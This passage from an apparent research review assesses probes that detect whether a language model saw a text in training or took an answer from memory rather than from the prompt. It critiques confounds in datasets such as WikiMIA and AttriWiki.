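where $h^{c}_\ell$ and $h^{0}_\ell$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ with and without the passage, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences varied most across 100 passages. A logistic regression then used all the features to predict whether the model had seen the passage in training.

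The probe was tested on nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 250 passages from WikiMIA, a collection of older and newer Wikipedia text. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 and averaged 0.836. Standard membership tests, which use only the probability the model gives to the passage, reached at most 0.60. Nearly all of the signal came from the internal states, since dropping the other two levels lowered the average only to 0.833. The probe also worked when the models summarised passages or answered questions about them, and on excerpts from books.

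Some of the paper's figures need caution. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reports both 0.778 and 0.957 on the same collection and task. A variant of the method that used the membership labels to choose the direction $v_\ell$ scored between 0.97 and 0.98. But the researchers chose that direction using 100 of the 250 passages they then tested on, so the features already reflected the labels of some test passages.

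The researchers write that membership in the training data makes it possible for a model to generate from memory but doesn't guarantee it, and that their method can't certify the source of any single output, despite what the paper's subtitle suggests. They explain in their first appendix that a model can read a passage from the prompt even if it saw that passage in training, while a passage it never saw can resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall. Membership therefore only makes recall more likely, and the probe looks for a difference between seen and unseen passages as groups. The researchers add that the absence of a difference doesn't show that a model is safe, and that something correlated with membership could be causing any difference found.

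They also go too far in describing membership as necessary for attributing an answer to memory. In their own example, a passage that was not in the training data triggers recall, so the model answers from memory without having seen that document. Models also draw on memory when they supply birthplaces for invented people, even though the training data contained no such facts.

### Differences in date, topic and difficulty

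A membership probe is trained on two groups of texts and can use any difference between them to tell them apart. Ideally, the only difference would be that the language model trained on one group. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in their experiments on counterfactual memorisation by choosing each model's training documents at random. Outside researchers cannot do that for a finished commercial model, so they usually pick texts from before and after some date.

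Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much such a choice reveals about membership. They built classifiers that used only the texts, without a language model. On WikiMIA, checking whether a passage mentions a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the members at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A classifier based only on which words a passage contains identified 94.7%. The best published test that used a language model identified 43.2%.

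The book excerpts have the same problem. In BookMIA, the members come from books that GPT-3 had memorised, and the non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. A word-based classifier told them apart with an AUC of 0.914, and still reached 0.803 when Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both its training set and its test set. These are the two collections on which the probe of Yu, Xing and colleagues succeeds.

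The difference between a run with the passage and a run without it can reflect the passage's date, subject and difficulty as well as any trace of training. For example, if the passage describes an election in 2023, only the run that includes the passage contains that information, so subtracting the other run leaves the information in the difference.

When Yu, Xing and colleagues replaced the non-members with those closest in topic to the members, the AUC stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 in the three models they tested. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain most of the signal, but the matched non-members still came from the later period. When they shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to chance. This rules out a classifier that merely fits noise, but one that relies on dates would also fall to chance, because shuffled labels are unrelated to dates. The weak results of the standard tests are some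 evidence against difficulty as an explanation, since they suggest that the two groups were about equally easy for the models to predict. The study's baselines don't include a classifier given only the passages, a check that is needed in light of the work of Das and colleagues.

The labels are also doubtful. Yu, Xing and colleagues date WikiMIA's non-members to after February 2018, while Das and colleagues date them to after January 2023. All nine models came out in 2024, so their developers could easily have trained them on Wikipedia pages from 2018, and perhaps on some from 2023. Yu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their labels indicate likely exposure to a text, not verified inclusion in the training data.

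The result was very different on a third collection, MIMIR, where the probe scored between 0.485 and 0.552, which is chance. Yu, Xing and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR taking its members from the Pile and its non-members from other sources, which would mix up membership with document type. But Duan and colleagues, who created MIMIR, say they took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, separately for each source. If so, the Wikipedia members and non-members come from the same source and period. Even if the non-members did come from other sources, the chance scores would be odd, because a difference in document type normally makes two groups easier to tell apart.

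MIMIR also can't establish that the probe relies on dates and fails once they no longer differ. Its labels are correct for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, but the nine models may have been trained on both groups of Wikipedia pages. Even for Pythia the groups overlap, since on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also occur in the Pile's training text.

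### What better controls leave

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, included the missing baseline, a classifier that reads only the text. They counted a membership probe as informative only if it beat this classifier and its performance fell to chance when the labels were shuffled. On a harder version of WikiMIA, a probe on Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.78, well above the text-only classifier. On two datasets from the post-training of Tulu 3, an open model, the best results were about 0.55 and 0.61.

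The higher figure may still partly reflect differences in date, because the harder version of WikiMIA also splits its texts by time. A language model encodes far more about when events happened than a word-counting classifier does, so a probe on its activations could date a passage that the simple baseline can't. The lower figures come from data where researchers know what the developers included, and they suggest a weak signal.

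In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) controlled the training themselves. The model they used fills in missing values in tables and differs in many ways from a language model, but their design shows how to deal with each confound. They removed duplicate rows, matched members and non-members on the values to be predicted, and compared every score with the same model's score before fine-tuning, so that easy rows wouldn't look memorised. The prompt included copies of the row with every possible answer, so it gave no clue to the right one.

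After these precautions, the AUC reached at most 0.67. The researchers found a memorisation signal in 12% of their runs with small batches and in 1.8% with larger batches. More than half of the small-batch runs instead damaged the model so badly that its outputs could be mistaken for memorisation. When the researchers trained on several tables at once with randomly chosen rows, as a developer would, the signal mostly disappeared.

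Even a good membership probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Yu, Xing and colleagues added noise to blocks of layers, which lowered the probe's AUC by 0.021 for a late block of Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.408 for an early block of Qwen2.5-14B. They call this causal evidence. It shows that those layers carry or pass on the information the probe reads, but they did not test whether the noise changed the source of the model's answers.

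Dai and colleagues similarly distinguish between information that a trained classifier can extract from a layer and information that the model's own output stage can use. In the early layers of the models they tested, a classifier could predict something about the correct next token, but the output stage applied to the same activations did worse than guessing from token frequencies.

They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-7B on a set of maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers and a standard format. The accuracy gap between 64 problems in the set and 64 held-out ones grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, although with so few problems the true gap could be close to the original one. A membership test based on the loss still did no better than chance. Such a test can therefore miss a text even though training on it changed how the model answers.

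### When memory and context agree

A search tool often retrieves pages that the model also saw in training. If a page gives Warsaw as Poland's capital and the model answers "Warsaw", both the page and the model's memory support the answer, and the output doesn't show which one the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues call this problem the attribution blind spot and built their method for it. Most of the experiments on conflicting prompts avoid it.

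A correct citation doesn't show whether a model took its answer from the cited page, because the model can cite the page correctly and still have produced the answer from its parameters. Checking that the answer agrees with the page doesn't show this either, since it would agree in both cases. Training-data membership also can't identify the source, because whether the fact was in the training data doesn't depend on which source the model used.

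Testers can learn more by changing the prompt. For example, they can ask the question without the page, then ask it again with the page included but "Warsaw" changed to "London."

| Answer without the page | Answer when the page says London | Likely source of the original "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | London | The page, though memory could have supplied the answer |
| Warsaw | Warsaw | Memory, or the page if the model rejected the altered version |
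| Kraków | London | The page |
| Kraków | Warsaw | Other clues on the page, such as a mention of the Vistula |

The second row is ambiguous because a model may read "Warsaw" from the original page and answer from memory only when the edited page looks wrong, as GPT-4o did with implausible drug doses in ClashEval. Trying several plausible replacements and changing everything on the page that points to Warsaw would make the result less ambiguous.

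In the first row, either source was enough. The original answer relied on the page, but the model could have answered without it.

### Labelling the source instead of membership

A probe for the source of an answer needs training examples whose source is known, and one way to get them is to use prompts that contradict what the model learned. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They labelled the answer "Italy" as context, "France" as memory and anything else as neither. These labels depend on how the model responded to the prompt, so two facts that it saw equally often in training can get different labels.

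The researchers then switched off 12 neurons in the last layer of a small model, Phi-1.5, by fixing each at its average value. This changed the source of an answer more often than switching off random neurons did, but the effect was small. Of the answers that had come from neither memory nor the context, 2.5% now came from the context. For answers that had come from memory, the figure was only 0.4%, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were switched off.

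A model may process a contradiction differently from an ordinary page, so a probe trained on labels from conflicts may learn to detect how the model handles the contradiction. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (February 2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* with AttriWiki, a dataset in which only one source can supply each answer.

They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selected names of people, places and other things from each passage. They asked the model for each name in three ways without showing it the passage, and counted the name as known if any of the three worked. The models knew roughly half the names. Each passage then ended with a cue such as "The town is called", and what the researchers removed from the passage depended on the test:

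- **Known names.** They deleted every mention of the name, so that the model had to recall it.
- **Unknown names.** They left the name in and deleted a different one, so that the model had to read the answer from the passage.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All come from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in training data, so a membership classifier would probably label nearly all of them "seen" and fail to separate answers based on memory from answers based on context. About half of the Qwen2.5-7B examples are memory-based, so treating "seen" as "memory" would be right about half the time for that model.

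The probe applies logistic regression to a weighted average of the activations from all layers. Brink and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, averaged over the two classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of examples that the probe finds with the share of its classifications into that class that are right. At the first generated token, before the model had finished the name, the score was between 0.91 and 0.92. A slightly more complex probe applied to the last token of the name reached 0.96.

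Unlike Yu, Xing and colleagues, they trained classifiers on the text alone, which scored between 0.65 and 0.67. Passages about well-known things use somewhat different words from passages about obscure ones, so the classifiers can infer part of the answer from word choice. The probe does much better than these classifiers, but the activations could also encode how well known something is more precisely than word counts can.

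### Whether forced answers resemble free ones

The probe's accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.996 on two other datasets, SQuAD and WebQuestions, but this result is weaker than it looks because a classifier that checked only whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored perfectly on both. Every SQuAD question came with a passage and had "context" as the correct label, while no WebQuestions question had a passage and the correct label was always "memory".

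Brink and colleagues tested for that shortcut by giving models questions they could already answer, together with an unrelated passage. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it isn't just detecting whether a passage is present. When the unrelated passage contained the right answer, the probe's accuracy dropped to 0.724 and the more complex probe's to 0.541. Some of the attributions counted as errors may be correct, because a model could have taken the answer from the passage even though the passage was about something else. But the drop also suggests that the probes partly detect whether the answer appears in the prompt.

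This matters most when both memory and the context could supply the answer, as is usual for a well-known fact on a retrieved page. The probe classified 87.1% of such answers as context-based. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models favour the context when both sources are available, and they point out that a probe that only recognised stored facts would have classified the answers as memory-based. However, we would also expect this result from a probe that partly detects whether the answer is in the prompt. These answers had no independent labels, so the 87.1% can't confirm that the probe was right.

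In the probe's training data, known names were always missing from the passage and unknown names were always in it, so the probe was never trained on a known name that also appears in the passage. The model's internal process may also differ between this case, where it could recall the answer but the passage supplies it, and one where the passage lacks the answer and the model has to rely on memory.

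The best evidence on free choice comes from conflicting prompts, where both sources are available and the answer shows which one the model used. The AttriWiki probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on these prompts without any training on conflicts. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, which was trained on conflicts, scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The AttriWiki probe therefore carries over to cases where the model has a choice, but its scores are clearly lower than on forced cases, and conflicting prompts don't test what happens when the two sources agree.

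Even a probe that perfectly predicted whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory might not be reading the signal that the model uses to choose between them. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) makes this point about internal signals that predict whether a model will follow the prompt. Artificially strengthening such a signal can change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses the signal to choose. The researchers therefore swapped the signal's natural values between prompts that presented a false statement with high authority and prompts that presented it with low authority, and tested whether the source of the answer changed.

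Someone could run a similar test of the AttriWiki probe on cases where memory and context agree. They would take facts that the model can recall, supply a page that states each one correctly, and record whether the probe labels each answer "memory" or "context". They would then replace the fact on the page with several plausible alternatives and see whether the answer changes to match. If the probe is right about free answers, the ones it labels "context" should change with the page much more often than the ones it labels "memory".
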